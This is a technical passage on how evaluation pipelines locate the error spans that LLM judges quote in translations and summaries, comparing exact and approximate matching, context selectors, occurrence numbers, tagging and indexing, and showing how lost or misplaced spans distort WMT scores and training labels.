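On inspection, the model in the last row identified false facts reasonably well, but Huang and colleagues call the mapping "extremely unreliable". This is a reason to be cautious about asking another LLM to locate unplaced quotations. However, mapping a fact is harder than finding a slightly altered string, and the model was the small GPT-4o-mini.

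Comparing the original answer with a corrected one makes use of the model's tendency to correct errors. If the model rewrites "recieved" as "received", the difference between the two texts shows where the error is. The system marks words that the correction deletes or replaces, but not words the correction adds. The method also used o1, a more expensive reasoning model, so its score isn't directly comparable with the other two.

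Hikal and colleagues told their models to copy "word-for-word and character-for-character" but still added approximate matching, because the models changed capitals, added spaces and cut words short. They describe comparing the quotations with "ground truth" spans, but none were available for the unlabeled test answers, so the program presumably searched the answers themselves. The system came first in Arabic and Basque, ahead of the entry by Huang and colleagues in second place. This ranking doesn't show that approximate matching helps, because Hikal and colleagues didn't report results without it and the two systems differed in other ways. They used different models, and only Huang and colleagues retrieved outside information, which raised their English overlap from 0.44 to 0.56.

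A third team, Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), ranked first in Spanish. In *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, they mention only "custom functions" for finding the positions. They also tried having the model report misspellings such as "Stoveren" but stopped because the task's annotators had often left them unmarked. Mu-SHROOM therefore gives little information about the errors that are hardest to locate.

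The judge doesn't have to copy a long passage in full. *MedSlice* (2025) describes a system that divides clinical notes into sections by having the model return only the first five and last five words of each. The program slides a five-word window over the note and accepts a similarity above 80%, since exact matches of all five words were uncommon. The model copies ten words however long the section is, which limits the copying errors that come with length. But one false match at either end puts that boundary of the section in the wrong place.

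LangExtract keeps a record of how it found each passage. It compares tokens (here roughly words) instead of characters. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, from the documentation of the Elixir version, lists four results:

- *exact*: the words occur in the text as an unbroken run, ignoring case;
- *lesser*: only the opening words of the quotation occur as a run;
- *fuzzy*: enough of the words occur in the right order, possibly with others in between;
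- *not found*.

For a fuzzy match, LangExtract checks two ratios. Coverage is the number of matched words divided by the number of words in the quotation, and density is the number of matched words divided by the length of the passage. The density requirement stops a few common words scattered over a paragraph from counting as a match. If several passages qualify, LangExtract chooses the shortest.

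Matching by words has different weaknesses from matching by characters. It counts a single swapped pair of letters as much as a completely different word. In "received documents", only the second word matches, so coverage is 0.5, and for "received" alone it is 0. If the judge reduces "the the" to one article and returns "sent on the 5th of May", the rules give a lesser match that stops after "sent on the" and covers three of the seven characters of the error. LangExtract's *Changelog* labels lesser and fuzzy matches separately because, by their definitions, a lesser match is too short, while a fuzzy match can include words outside the quotation. The Elixir version of the library can also give different positions from Google's original, because it places each leftover quotation separately, while the original compares them together.

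When LangExtract can't find an extraction in the source text, it keeps the extraction but leaves its position empty. Its documentation advises users to filter these entries out, partly because models sometimes return text from the examples in the prompt. A judge with example errors in its prompt can do the same, and looser matching would then assign an example error a position in the text being judged.

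### When approximate matching is worth using

Semin and colleagues object that approximate matching solves only part of the problem, may add errors of its own and doesn't address the cause. They don't measure how many errors it adds, so the objection rests on cases like the two doses.

The objection is strongest for short quotations, numbers and repetitive texts, such as contracts and dosing schedules. It is weaker for a long, distinctive quotation with one changed word, because usually only one passage resembles it. It also matters less when a person will check the highlights than when the spans become training labels.

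A pipeline that uses approximate matching should compare the best match with the next-best match elsewhere in the text, as well as with a threshold. In the dose example, the two candidates are one edit apart. A rule that requires a lead of at least two edits would leave the quotation unplaced, which is better than marking the correct dose as an error. The two passages compared must not overlap, because shifting a match by one character always produces a close competitor. The rule can't catch a quotation that exactly matches the wrong place, such as "15 mg". Only a longer quotation would help in that case.

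It also helps to store the kind of match and the similarity with every span. langextract-rust has separate settings for allowing approximate and partial matches. If the kind of match is stored, a developer can decide later which matches to use, for instance by showing approximate matches to an editor but leaving them out of the training data.

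## Quotations that fit several places, and errors with no text to quote

A judge can copy a passage exactly and the program can still put the error in the wrong place. In the running example, "The recieved documents was sent on the the 5th of May", a search for "the" marks the first of the doubled articles, at [35,38). If the human annotator marked only the second, at [39,42), the two spans share no characters, and the judge gets no credit for an error it found and copied correctly. Approximate matching can't help, because both articles match the quotation exactly.

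The more often a quoted string occurs in a translation, the less likely its first occurrence is to be the error. If a judge quotes a comma as an error and the translation contains 12 commas, choosing the first is correct only one time in 12, assuming each is equally likely to be the error.

### Taking the first match

Recent pipelines still take the first match. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) asked four LLMs for the text and character positions of each error. For every model, at least 80% of the positions pointed to text that differed from the quotation. The researchers therefore ignored the positions, searched for the quoted text and used the first match. They call this a simple heuristic and say future work needs a better way to locate spans.

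One would expect this heuristic to do the most damage with punctuation errors. On a test set of long passages (the English ones averaged 144 words), the models' F1 against human annotators was between 0.02 and 0.06 for punctuation errors, compared with 0.28 between humans. A punctuation error counted as found only if the model's span touched a human span of the same category, so a model that correctly reported an error scored nothing if its span was on the wrong comma. But Almaghout and colleagues didn't test how much of the gap comes from misplaced spans. The models also did badly on spelling errors (0.01 to 0.06, compared with 0.14 between humans), and a misspelled word is much less likely than a comma to occur twice.

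The forward search that Kasner and colleagues use helps only if the judge reports every occurrence of a repeated string. If only the third of five commas is wrong, the search still stops at the first comma after the previous match.

### Quoting the words around the error

Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of error spans in the human MQM annotations of WMT 2024 English–German translations appeared more than once in their text. Many were punctuation marks or short, frequent words.

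GemSpanEval is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human MQM annotations to return errors as JSON. The training data already contained the correct positions, so a program could check which spans were ambiguous. It added the previous and next words to each ambiguous span, and kept extending the context until the string occurred only once. For Chinese and Japanese, which don't separate words with spaces, it added one character at a time. Unique spans got no context, which keeps the output short but means the model has to detect ambiguous spans itself.

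In the system's submission to WMT 2025, 22% of the error spans were not unique, but they held only 5% of the characters in all error spans. On the 2024 English–German data, the context raised character-level F1 by just 0.08 points on a scale of 100. (When the model got stuck repeating itself and produced invalid JSON for the submission, the team used the output of an earlier version, which gave no context.)

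The gain is small mainly because the ambiguous spans are short. The two percentages imply that they were on average less than a fifth as long as the others. Even if the program had misplaced all of them without the context, correcting them would have moved only 5% of the marked characters. Most of those characters would still not have matched a human annotation, because the model's F1 on this data was only about 21 to 22. If short spans are about as accurate as long ones, context could add at most about one point. The possible gain is even smaller because the first match is sometimes correct.

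Marking the wrong place can matter much more to an editor who checks errors one by one than to a character-level score. Suppose a judge reports nine faulty phrases of 20 characters each and one faulty comma. The comma is 1 of 181 marked characters, so marking the wrong comma hardly changes the score. But it is one of the ten errors the editor has to check. The editor sees a correct comma, and may dismiss the report as a false alarm or delete a comma that should have stayed.

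### Keeping the context separate from the error

Returning the context as a single string can fail when the error is a repeated word. Under GemSpanEval's rule, the context for the second "the" in the running example would be "the the 5th". That string is unique in the sentence, but it contains "the" twice, so a program that takes the first "the" in it gets the wrong one again.

Separate fields for the text before and after the error avoid this. The *Web Annotation Data Model*, a 2017 standard from the W3C, the consortium that develops standards for the web, defines such a format for notes on web pages. Its TextQuoteSelector has a field for the selected text (*exact*), one for the text just before it (*prefix*) and one for the text just after it (*suffix*). The second "the" would look like this:

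```
{"prefix": "the ", "exact": "the", "suffix": " 5th"}
```

Only [39,42) has these words on both sides. The standard's example also uses a spelling mistake. A reader selects "anotation", with the prefix "this is an " and the suffix " that has some".

The standard, however, uses quotations because web pages change, and the W3C warns that a selector based on stored positions is "very brittle" when they do. The text a judge evaluates stays the same, so positions would work well if the model could report them reliably. Annotation software can also copy all three strings directly from the page, while an LLM has to generate them, and every extra word is another chance to make a copying error. The learner texts that Semin and colleagues used had an error about every 61 characters, so the context will sometimes contain a second mistake that the model may correct.

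The program can still locate a quotation when the judge miscopies the text around it. It can first find every exact copy of the quoted text and then choose the one whose surroundings are most similar to the prefix and suffix. With only a few candidates, a typo that the judge corrected in the prefix will rarely change the result.

If several places still fit, the standard treats all of them as selected. Sanderson (2015), in *Clarify TextQuoteSelector without prefix/suffix*, had proposed this rule for quotations without context and recommended a longer prefix or suffix for more precision. Selecting every match works well for the doubled article, where it covers six of the error's seven characters, but for the faulty comma it would highlight all 12 commas.

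Searching a smaller area also reduces the number of candidates. The W3C standard allows one selector to pick out a paragraph and another to find a quotation inside it. A judge could do the same by returning a paragraph number with each quotation, which Almaghout and colleagues ask for in one of their prompts.

Context also helps point a model to a word. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) detects suspicious words in an LLM's answer statistically. It then shows another model each suspicious word with the words before and after it, and has that model work out where the false passage starts and ends.

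### Numbering the occurrences

Instead of context, a judge can return an occurrence number, such as 2 for the second "the". Semin and colleagues tested this on their synthetic pattern-lookup task, designed to contain many repeated strings. The model has to find a pattern among random words, but only where a condition holds. One instruction is to find every word followed by "dry", unless "house" comes before it. The same string can therefore be a correct answer in one place and a wrong one in another.

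| Task | Model | F1 without number | F1 with number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern lookup | Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 70.1 |
| Pattern lookup | GPT-5-mini | 48.4 | 76.4 |
| Learners' grammatical errors | Qwen3-8B | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| Learners' grammatical errors | GPT-5-mini | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| Translation errors | Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Translation errors | GPT-5-mini | 12.1 | 12.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B improved even more on pattern lookup, from 48.5 to 86.5. The gains on grammatical errors were modest but larger than the usual variation between random seeds. There was no clear benefit on translation errors.

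Semin and colleagues explain the last result by saying that error spans in translations are mostly unique. That seems to conflict with the 21% that Juraska and colleagues found, but the two groups used different annotations. Semin and colleagues used ESA annotations, which have no separate category for punctuation, and their translations averaged only 250 characters, which leaves little room for repetition. Both groups scored by characters, so an improvement on commas and short words would barely change the scores. The result is therefore weak evidence against numbering the occurrences in long translations.

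The more serious objection to occurrence numbers is that the model has to count. To identify the seventh comma in a text, it has to keep track of the previous six without writing them down, and LLMs are unreliable at this. Reasoning before answering helped only a little, raising Qwen3-8B's score on pattern lookup with occurrence numbers from 70.1 to 75.4.

The judge and the program must also count in the same way. In the running example, the second lower-case "the" is the third article if the capitalized "The" at the start is counted. A judge could reasonably answer 3, but a case-sensitive program would find only two candidates. Both must also start from the same number. Semin and colleagues describe an earlier format that starts at 0, while their own starts at 1. If the judge starts at 0 and the program at 1, the judge's answer of "1" for the second article makes the program select the first.

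A wrong occurrence number often goes unnoticed because any number up to the total count leads to an exact match, while a wrong prefix is easier to detect because it usually fits none of the candidates. This favors context in long texts, but Semin and colleagues didn't test context and Juraska and colleagues didn't test numbers, so there is no direct comparison. As a precaution, a pipeline could ask the judge for both and leave the quotation unplaced if they point to different occurrences.

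### When the error is a missing word

The sentence "The documents were sent the 5th of May" is missing "on". A judge can describe this error but has no text to quote. A pipeline can store its position as a zero-length span between two characters, here [23,23), directly after "sent".

For learners' grammatical errors, Semin and colleagues told the models to quote the token just before the gap. The program finds "sent" at [19,23) and moves the position past it, to 23. This makes an omission searchable, but it has several costs:

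- The preceding word may be a common one. In "She arrived in morning and stayed in bed", the judge has to quote "in", which occurs twice.
- If the first word of a text is missing, there is no preceding word to quote.
- The program has to know that the quoted word is correct. If the judge labels the gap as a wrong word instead of a missing one, the program may mark "sent" as the error.
- The position has to be exact. Semin and colleagues count a gap as found only if both positions are identical, so a program that puts the gap after the space, at [24,24), gets no credit.

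Their metric weights each gap as a single character, so a missing word counts for one eighth as much as the misspelling "recieved". They also report one score for all grammatical errors, which doesn't show how well the workaround recovers missing words.

Quoting the words on both sides of the gap would remove some of these costs. With "sent " as the prefix, an empty string as the selected text and "the 5th" as the suffix, the judge marks no correct word as an error, and a gap at the start of the text only needs a suffix. (A judge that returns the whole text with tags can simply put an empty pair of tags in the gap.)

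When a translation omits words, they are usually in the source text, so the judge can quote them from there. GemSpanEval does this, although the WMT 2025 task didn't use omissions. In the MQM prompt of Almaghout and colleagues, every quotation has a flag that shows whether it is from the source or the translation, and the program searches the corresponding text. Without such a flag, if a translation leaves out "Berlin" in one sentence but mentions it in another, the program can search the translation and mark the correct mention as an error. Even with the flag, the editor learns what is missing but not where to insert it.

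Their ESA prompt has the judge mark an omission by writing "missing" in place of the start and end and leaving the text empty, so it records no position. With this prompt, the models' F1 on omissions ranged from 0.07 to 0.15, compared with 0.20 between human annotators. With the MQM prompt, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.30, compared with 0.36 between humans, but the translations were different, so we can't tell which format works better. In both cases the human annotators often disagreed about what was missing, so difficulty finding the position only partly explains a judge's low score on omissions.

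## How lost and misplaced spans change scores and training labels

A pipeline that can't place a quotation usually drops it, and the scoring program then treats those characters as text the judge considered correct. How much this costs depends on the scoring rule. The usual measure in translation evaluation is character-level F1. Let *G* be the number of characters in the human annotators' error spans (the gold spans), *J* the number in the judge's spans, and *B* the number in both:

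```
precision = B / J
recall    = B / G
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision falls when the judge marks correct text as an error, and recall falls when it misses errors. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only if both are high.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that WMT used in 2025. At each character, the scorer compares the numbers of major and minor errors in the gold spans with those in the judge's spans. A character earns full credit if the severity agrees and half credit if it doesn't. *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs* (Yeom, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scorer ignores omissions. Reporting a missing word therefore doesn't change the score unless the program places the report on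 a correct word, where it counts as a false alarm.

The 2025 scorer also counts a character twice if two of the judge's spans cover it, whereas the 2023 and 2024 scorer only checked whether any span did. This changes scores when a quoted string is repeated in the translation. Suppose a translation has two faulty commas and the judge reports both, but the program places both quotations on the first. The older rule gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The 2025 rule counts the duplicate as a false alarm, so precision also drops to 0.5.

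### One altered quotation

Suppose a translation has four gold spans of 10, 10, 20 and 20 characters. The judge finds all four errors with the right boundaries and severities, but it misquotes one of the 20-character spans, so exact matching fails to locate that span.

| What the pipeline does with the altered quotation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards it | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
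| Counts it as a false alarm | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Repairs it and finds the right place | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judge's reply is the same in every row. Approximate matching that picks a 20-character passage with no error in it also gives 0.67, so a failed repair scores lower than no repair. If the judge had copied everything exactly but labeled one 20-character major error as minor, it would have scored 0.83 with half credit, so getting an error's severity wrong lowers the score less than miscopying one letter of it.

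A lost span makes the judge look worse, but it makes the translation look better if the program calculates the MQM penalty from the placed spans. If two of the four errors are major and two are minor, the full penalty is 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12 points. Losing a major error reduces it to 7. A metric like GEMBA-MQM would still subtract 12, because it counts the errors in the reply without placing them.

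### The WMT rules for 2026

Character-level F1 gives a long error more weight than a short one. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) object to this because human annotators assign each error a severity regardless of its length. They propose match with partial overlap and partial credit (MPP), which pairs each of the judge's spans with at most one gold span, choosing the pairs that give the highest F-score. For each pair, precision is the overlap divided by the length of the judge's span, and recall is the overlap divided by the length of the gold span. Averaging precision over all the judge's spans and recall over all the gold spans gives every error the same weight.

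WMT (2026) made MPP the main measure for its error detection task, with the one change that a minor error counts a quarter as much as a major one. In the four-span example, with two errors of each severity, which loss is worse depends on the measure.

| What happens to one error | Character-level F1 | MPP | MPP with severity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 characters, major: discarded | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
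| 20 characters, major: marked in the wrong place | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 characters, minor: discarded | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10 characters, minor: marked in the wrong place | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

An altered comma now counts as much as an altered sentence of the same severity, so the score is more sensitive to short, ambiguous quotations, which hardly affect a character count.

The 2026 rules require each error span to start and end inside the translation, with the end after the start. A zero-length span for a missing word is therefore invalid, and participants report omissions in a separate field as none, minor or major. The format has no field for an error with an unknown position, so a team that cannot locate a quotation has to drop the error or guess its position.

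Dropping a span can also change the translation's quality score, because WMT calculates the score from the spans unless a team opts out. The score starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The four errors in the example give 75, and losing a major one raises this to 85. A translation with a single major error covering the whole segment gets 0. If the judge miscopies one character of that segment and the pipeline drops the quotation, the submission contains no errors and the translation scores 100.

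The same submission would also label the segment error-free. WMT's (2026) overview of the evaluation tasks describes error-free segments as ones that people can publish or use without further human intervention. An unusable translation could therefore be published because a quotation was lost.

The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) avoids this by separating the score from the positions. Some of the errors it looks for, including some inconsistencies, involve several separate places in a text. It leaves an error out of the span output if the error can't be tied to a single position. But it calculates the quality score from the full list of errors and labels a segment error-free only if that list is empty. The same design would work for unplaced quotations.

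### How much overlap counts as a match

Other recent work uses different measures. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) reports the WMT25 measure with and without the severity rule. Xu and colleagues compare labels for whole words, using the Matthews correlation coefficient and F1. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) also pairs spans one to one but counts a pair as a full match if the two spans share even one character.

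In the running example, "The recieved documents was sent on the the 5th of May", the gold span might be "the the" while the program marks only the first "the". A rule that requires identical boundaries then gives no credit, MPP gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.43, and the single-character rule gives full credit. If the gold span is only the second "the", all three rules give no credit.

Perrella and colleagues tested the matching rules by adding more and more characters to both ends of spans from four LLM judges. Scores fell almost to zero after a few extra characters when the rule required identical boundaries. They rose under the single-character rule, because a longer span is more likely to touch a gold span. A pipeline whose approximate matching returns overly wide passages would get the same undeserved benefit. *Beyond Prompts* cites Perrella and colleagues for its metrics but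 uses the single-character rule, which they call unsuitable. However, it also checks its results under other ways of matching.

### When losing quotations raises the score

Perrella and colleagues also deleted spans at random from the judges' output. As they deleted more, the F-score fell under micro-averaging, which pools the spans of all translations before calculating the score, but rose under macro-averaging, which calculates a score for each translation and averages them. Discarding a quotation also deletes a span, so losing quotations can raise a pipeline's macro-averaged score.

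The reason is that many translations contain no gold errors. Perrella and colleagues give a translation an F-score of 1 if neither the judge nor the annotators marked anything, and 0 if only one of them did. A single false alarm in a translation with no gold errors therefore lowers its score from 1 to 0, but if the pipeline fails to place that quotation, the score goes back to 1. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, 77.4% of translations had no gold errors, so a pipeline that placed no quotations at all would get a macro-averaged F-score of 0.77.

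The choice between the two averages can reverse a system's rank. Perrella and colleagues compared 13 systems on part of the WMT25 data, and AutoLQA41 came last under micro-averaged MPP but first under macro-averaged MPP. Its recall was only 5.79 out of 100. Nothing suggests that it lost quotations, and it may just have reported few errors.

### Judges, languages and error types

Lost quotations lower scores and can also distort comparisons between judges. The comparisons would mostly hold if every judge lost the same share of every kind of quotation, but the losses are uneven. Suppose judge A finds 90% of the errors but alters a fifth of its quotations, while judge B finds 80% and copies all of them exactly. If the pipeline discards quotations it can't place, A's measured recall is 72% and B's is 80%. A developer who wants to improve error detection would choose B, even though A finds more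 errors.

Small losses can change a ranking because the scores are low and close together. If a judge with a precision and recall of 0.20 loses a tenth of its quotations at random, its F1 falls from 0.20 to about 0.19. In the ranking by Perrella and colleagues, second place (20.60) and fourth place (19.84) are less than one point apart on a 100-point scale.

Low recall with normal precision suggests that a pipeline may be dropping quotations. The published WMT25 figures are hard to use for this check because two papers disagree about which of the two is higher. For the entry by Yeom and colleagues, Lavie and colleagues report much higher recall than precision (25.89 against 4.81 for English–Korean and 41.64 against 8.47 for Japanese–Chinese). Perrella and colleagues rescored the same entry on these two language pairs and found averages of 35.18 for precision and 10.30 for recall. The two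 papers also disagree on GemSpanEval, Google's fine-tuned model, but in the opposite direction. Their scoring rules differ, but swapped precision and recall columns in one of the papers would explain both disagreements and would not affect F1.

Differences in the length of error spans distort comparisons between languages. In the WMT25 data, annotators often marked entire segments as wrong in translations into Maasai, while errors in Czech–German or English–Italian translations were mostly short and isolated. Copying a whole segment exactly is harder than copying a word, and a failure also lowers character-level F1 more. If a test set has one wrong segment of 300 characters and ten errors of 10 characters each, losing the long quotation removes 75% of the recall, while losing a short one removes 2.5%. Under unweighted MPP, losing either quotation removes 9%.

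Models distort the comparison between error types when they correct what they copy. Suppose a judge finds every error in a test set, 50 misspellings and 50 mistranslations, but corrects 20 of the misspellings while quoting them and alters one mistranslation. The pipeline can't place those 21 quotations, so it reports a recall of 60% for spelling and 98% for mistranslation. A developer might respond by adding more spelling examples to the prompt, even though the judge had already found every misspelling. The developer can't detect the problem from the category scores unless the pipeline also counts unplaced quotations by category.

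Lost spans can also distort a translation system's quality score if the score counts only errors whose quoted spans were located in the translation. Misspellings and unusual spacing are hard for the judge to copy exactly, so a system that produces many of them has more errors left out of its penalty, which can raise its score.

### Lost quotations in training labels

A lost quotation is harder to notice in training data than in a test score, because the passage it should have marked looks exactly like correct text. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that detects hallucinations from an LLM's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. For three of the six LLMs they studied, they used hallucination annotations from an existing dataset, RAGTruth. For the other three, they used Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, which returned unsupported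 passages as a JSON list of quotations.

Their program located the quotations by exact matching and discarded any it couldn't find. It labeled a token *incorrect* if any of its characters fell inside a span, and *correct* otherwise. For the monitor, it also grouped each response's tokens into windows of eight and labeled a window as hallucinated if it contained at least one incorrect token. A quotation that is a few characters too short has little effect on such coarse labels, but if the quotation is lost, every window it should have marked can become an example of correct text.

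Bar-Shalom and colleagues audited the labels for the first ten test responses from each model on each of three tasks, 90 in all. All 220 spans in these labels matched the text at their recorded positions. They conclude that "there is no offset drift" and that flagged spans are always aligned with the right tokens.

This result was close to guaranteed, because the program had obtained each position by finding a string identical to the quotation. If the judge had returned 220 quotations and copied all of them exactly, the audit would have found 220 out of 220. If it had returned 275 and altered 55, the program would have discarded the 55 and the audit would have given the same result. The placement rate would be 100% in the first case and 80% in the second. The audit can catch a bug in how the program stores or converts positions, but it can't detect altered quotations or an exact quotation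 that the program placed on the wrong occurrence.

A count of summaries without spans has the same weakness, because a summary also ends up without spans if the program discards every quotation the judge returned for it. The judge's labels for 17 of the 30 audited summaries contained no spans, which the paper takes as a sign that the judge doesn't mark errors in faithful summaries.

The manual part of the audit provides better evidence. The researchers compared each response with its source, the final spans and the judge's explanation. If a hallucination's quotation had been lost, the judge would appear to have missed the hallucination, but the researchers found few clear misses. Most mistakes were false alarms on supported text. This suggests that altered quotations were uncommon in the 90 responses, though it doesn't give a rate. The text was also easier to copy than a learner's essay,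 because hallucinated sentences are usually spelled correctly.

When a judge regularly loses one kind of error, the training labels for that error contradict each other. Suppose the judge detects every misspelling but corrects 60% of them while quoting. Of 100 similar misspellings in the training data, 40 are then labeled *incorrect* and 60 *correct*. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, a model that fits these labels well will give each misspelling a 40% chance of being an error. With the usual cutoff of 50%, the model will never flag one. More data from the same pipeline won't help, because the new labels will have the same proportions.

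### Replies that the program reads incorrectly

Errors can also disappear before the program searches for the quoted text. Yeom and colleagues ran GEMBA as a baseline on about 39,700 segments from six language pairs and changed its prompt to ask for JSON. The model often added explanations to the JSON, and the parser couldn't handle them, so they told the model to leave out all explanatory text.

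| Average over six language pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations allowed | 12.03 | 1.78 | 2.71 |
| Explanations forbidden | 15.99 | 20.18 | 16.50 |

Recall rose more than elevenfold and precision by a third, as one would expect if whole replies had been lost. The new instruction may also have changed which errors the model reported, so parsing may not explain the full difference. For English–Icelandic, F1 rose from 1.19 to 30.95.

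In both versions the model returned the faulty text itself, but in the first the parser never reached the quotations, so better copying or approximate matching could not have repaired that result. XCOMET-XXL, a model trained to mark translation errors, scored 16.31 without a reference translation. Without the fix, GEMBA would have seemed far worse than XCOMET-XXL instead of slightly better.

A collapse of this size is easy to notice. The 2026 WMT submission site showed participants a provisional score against the output of a simple baseline, and the rules listed an F-score below 0.1 as a possible sign of a mistake in running the system or assembling the file. A smaller failure, such as a parser that fails on one reply in ten, would not be caught by this check.

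Extra prose can cause the opposite problem when the parser can skip it. In the LEMON data, the judge sometimes listed a passage in the JSON and then withdrew it in the explanation after it. For example, it listed "The magazine issued an apology" and then wrote that the source supported this statement. The program read only the list, so it labeled the passage a hallucination. Bar-Shalom and colleagues estimate that this happened to 49 of the 2,967 spans in the full test set, or 1.7%.

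These 49 quotations were copied and placed correctly, so checking their positions wouldn't expose them. Forbidding prose, as Yeom and colleagues did, would remove the retraction but might leave the mistaken span in the list. Asking for the explanation first might prevent some of these cases, though it didn't always help in Kasner and colleagues' tests.

### Disagreement about where an error begins and ends

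Some of the gap between a judge and human annotators arises because they mark different amounts of text for the same error, even when copying and parsing work correctly. Suppose an annotator marks "the 5th of May" as a wrong date and the judge marks only "5th". The judge has found the error and copied it exactly, and the quotation has been placed correctly. Counted by character, its precision is 1 but its recall is 3/14, which gives an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0 if the quotation had been lost.

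Huang and Lane (2026) name ambiguous span boundaries as one of the main difficulties in evaluating hallucination detectors. Their benchmark, *SHAM-Bench*, combines 6,461 responses from six datasets with human annotations, covering tasks from summarization to translation. They scored detectors on individual tokens and on whole sentences, counting a sentence as hallucinated if it overlapped a marked span. GPT-5-mini, prompted to extract the false passages, reached an F1 of 0.498 on tokens and 0.691 on sentences.

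Scoring by sentence removes disagreements over boundaries within a sentence, which probably accounts for part of the difference. It also makes the task easier because a larger share of sentences than of tokens count as hallucinated. A misplaced quotation can still count as correct if it lands in the right sentence, but a lost one counts as a miss unless the judge marked something else in that sentence. A pipeline that still scores low when scored by sentence is therefore more likely to have missed or lost errors than to have drawn their boundaries differently.

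Human annotators never have to quote, but when Perrella and colleagues scored one set of expert annotations against another, MPP was still between 27.5 and 43.6 out of 100. A judge with no copying or parsing faults could therefore also score this low.

On Chinese–English translations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.0, about the same as the two sets of human annotations (39.8 and 42.1). Lost quotations can't have lowered its score much there, unless it otherwise matched the reference better than the annotators did. On the 2022 English–German translations, it scored 31.1, while the human annotations scored 43.6 and 41.3. That gap could come from missed errors, false alarms, different span boundaries or lost quotations.

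## Marking errors with tags or numbers instead of quotations

A judge can mark errors without quoting them. In tagging, it copies the whole text and puts tags around the faulty passages. In indexing, it returns only position numbers. A tagged copy of the running example looks like this, with 1 for a minor error:

```
The <e type="1">recieved</e> documents <e type="1">was</e> sent on <e type="1">the the</e> 5th of May.
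```

The program strips the tags and compares the remaining text with the original. If the two are identical, it finds each tag's position by counting the characters before it, not including other tags. The first opening tag is at 4 and its closing tag at 12. Repeated words cause no ambiguity. For example, tags around only the second "the" would give [39,42).

### When the tagged copy is not exact

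Tagging still requires the model to copy text, and more of it than quoting does. Here it must copy 54 characters, while exact quotations of the three errors would take 18. Suppose the model corrects two of the errors while copying and writes "received" and "were" inside the tags. "Received" is as long as "recieved", so it shifts nothing, but "were" is one letter longer than "was", so every later tag moves by one character and "the the" seems to start at 36 instead of 35.

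Semin and colleagues correct such shifts with a running offset. Their program treats the position in the stripped copy as an estimate and checks whether the original has the tagged words there. If not, the program searches the whole original and picks the occurrence closest to the estimate. This search puts "the the" back at position 35. It can't place "received" or "were", because neither word occurs in the original, even though the estimated position of "received" was right.

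The check can also pass by coincidence. If the model drops "The " from the start of the sentence and tags only the second lower-case "the", the estimate is 35 instead of 39. The original also has a "the" at 35, so the program accepts the wrong article.

Aligning the complete copy with the original, using the edit-distance table from approximate matching, would avoid both problems in this sentence, because the copy has "were" between "documents" and "sent", where the original has only "was". Semin and colleagues didn't test this method.

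A stricter program discards the whole output if the model's copy of the text contains any change. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, scored ordinary tagging this way and lost an average of 34.6% of outputs across six datasets. When the models instead returned quotations with a few words of context, the program couldn't find the context for 8.5% of the spans. The first figure counts whole outputs and the second counts single spans, so the difference in how many errors were lost depends on how many each discarded text contained. The tagging average also includes Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that often stopped early. Without reasoning, it stopped after an average of 32 tokens on legal passages and failed to reproduce 99% of them.

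Repairing the copy seems to matter most for long texts. On learners' essays, which average 867 characters, Gemma 4 31B reached an F1 of 52.9 with repair (Semin and colleagues) and 36.3 without it (Štulc and Drchal). On translations, which average 250 characters, it reached 14.2 with repair and 13.9 without. The two studies also used different prompts, so repair may not account for the whole difference.

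Tags have two smaller drawbacks. If the text already contains markup, as a web page does, the program must remove only the judge's tags. XML-like tags also can't properly mark two errors that partly overlap, while two quotations can.

### Guessing and looking up positions

With indexing, the answer for the running example is only three short lines:

```
[4:12] = 1
[23:26] = 1
[35:42] = 1
```

A model processes tokens, and nothing in its input shows that "recieved" starts at character 4. Semin and colleagues call such numbers "informed guesses". If the model answers [5:13], the program marks "ecieved " without detecting a mistake, because any number inside the text points to something. The program can often detect an altered quotation because the quotation matches nothing in the text.

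Current prompts differ on whether to ask for character positions. Xu and colleagues used a baseline prompt that forbids them and requires exact copied text. Almaghout and colleagues asked for both positions and quotations but ignored the positions, because most of them didn't match the quotations. Some may have been off by only one character, since their ESA prompt asks for an inclusive end position and a model may return an exclusive one.

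Writing the positions into the input spares the model most of the counting. Semin and colleagues put one in front of every word:

```
0::The 4::recieved 13::documents 23::was 27::sent 32::on 35::the 39::the 43::5th 47::of 50::May.
```

In a Czech translation, Gemma 4 31B first gave the span [247:261], which covers "tadla budete l" and cuts through two words. With numbers in the input marking where each word starts, it gave [253:266], which covers "budete letět" and the comma after it. The model still has to calculate where the last word ends, because the numbers mark only the starts.

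Numbering the words from 1 to 11 removes that calculation. The judge returns 2 for "recieved" and 7 to 8 for "the the", and the program looks up the characters. But a word number can't mark part of a word. In the translation data that Štulc and Drchal used, 22% of error spans begin or end inside a word, typically at a wrong inflectional ending.

Any numbering also interrupts the text. In the numbered example, the two articles are no longer adjacent, which could make the repetition harder to notice. Semin and colleagues suspect that the numbers interfere with how the model processes the meaning, but they didn't test this separately.

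### How the formats compare

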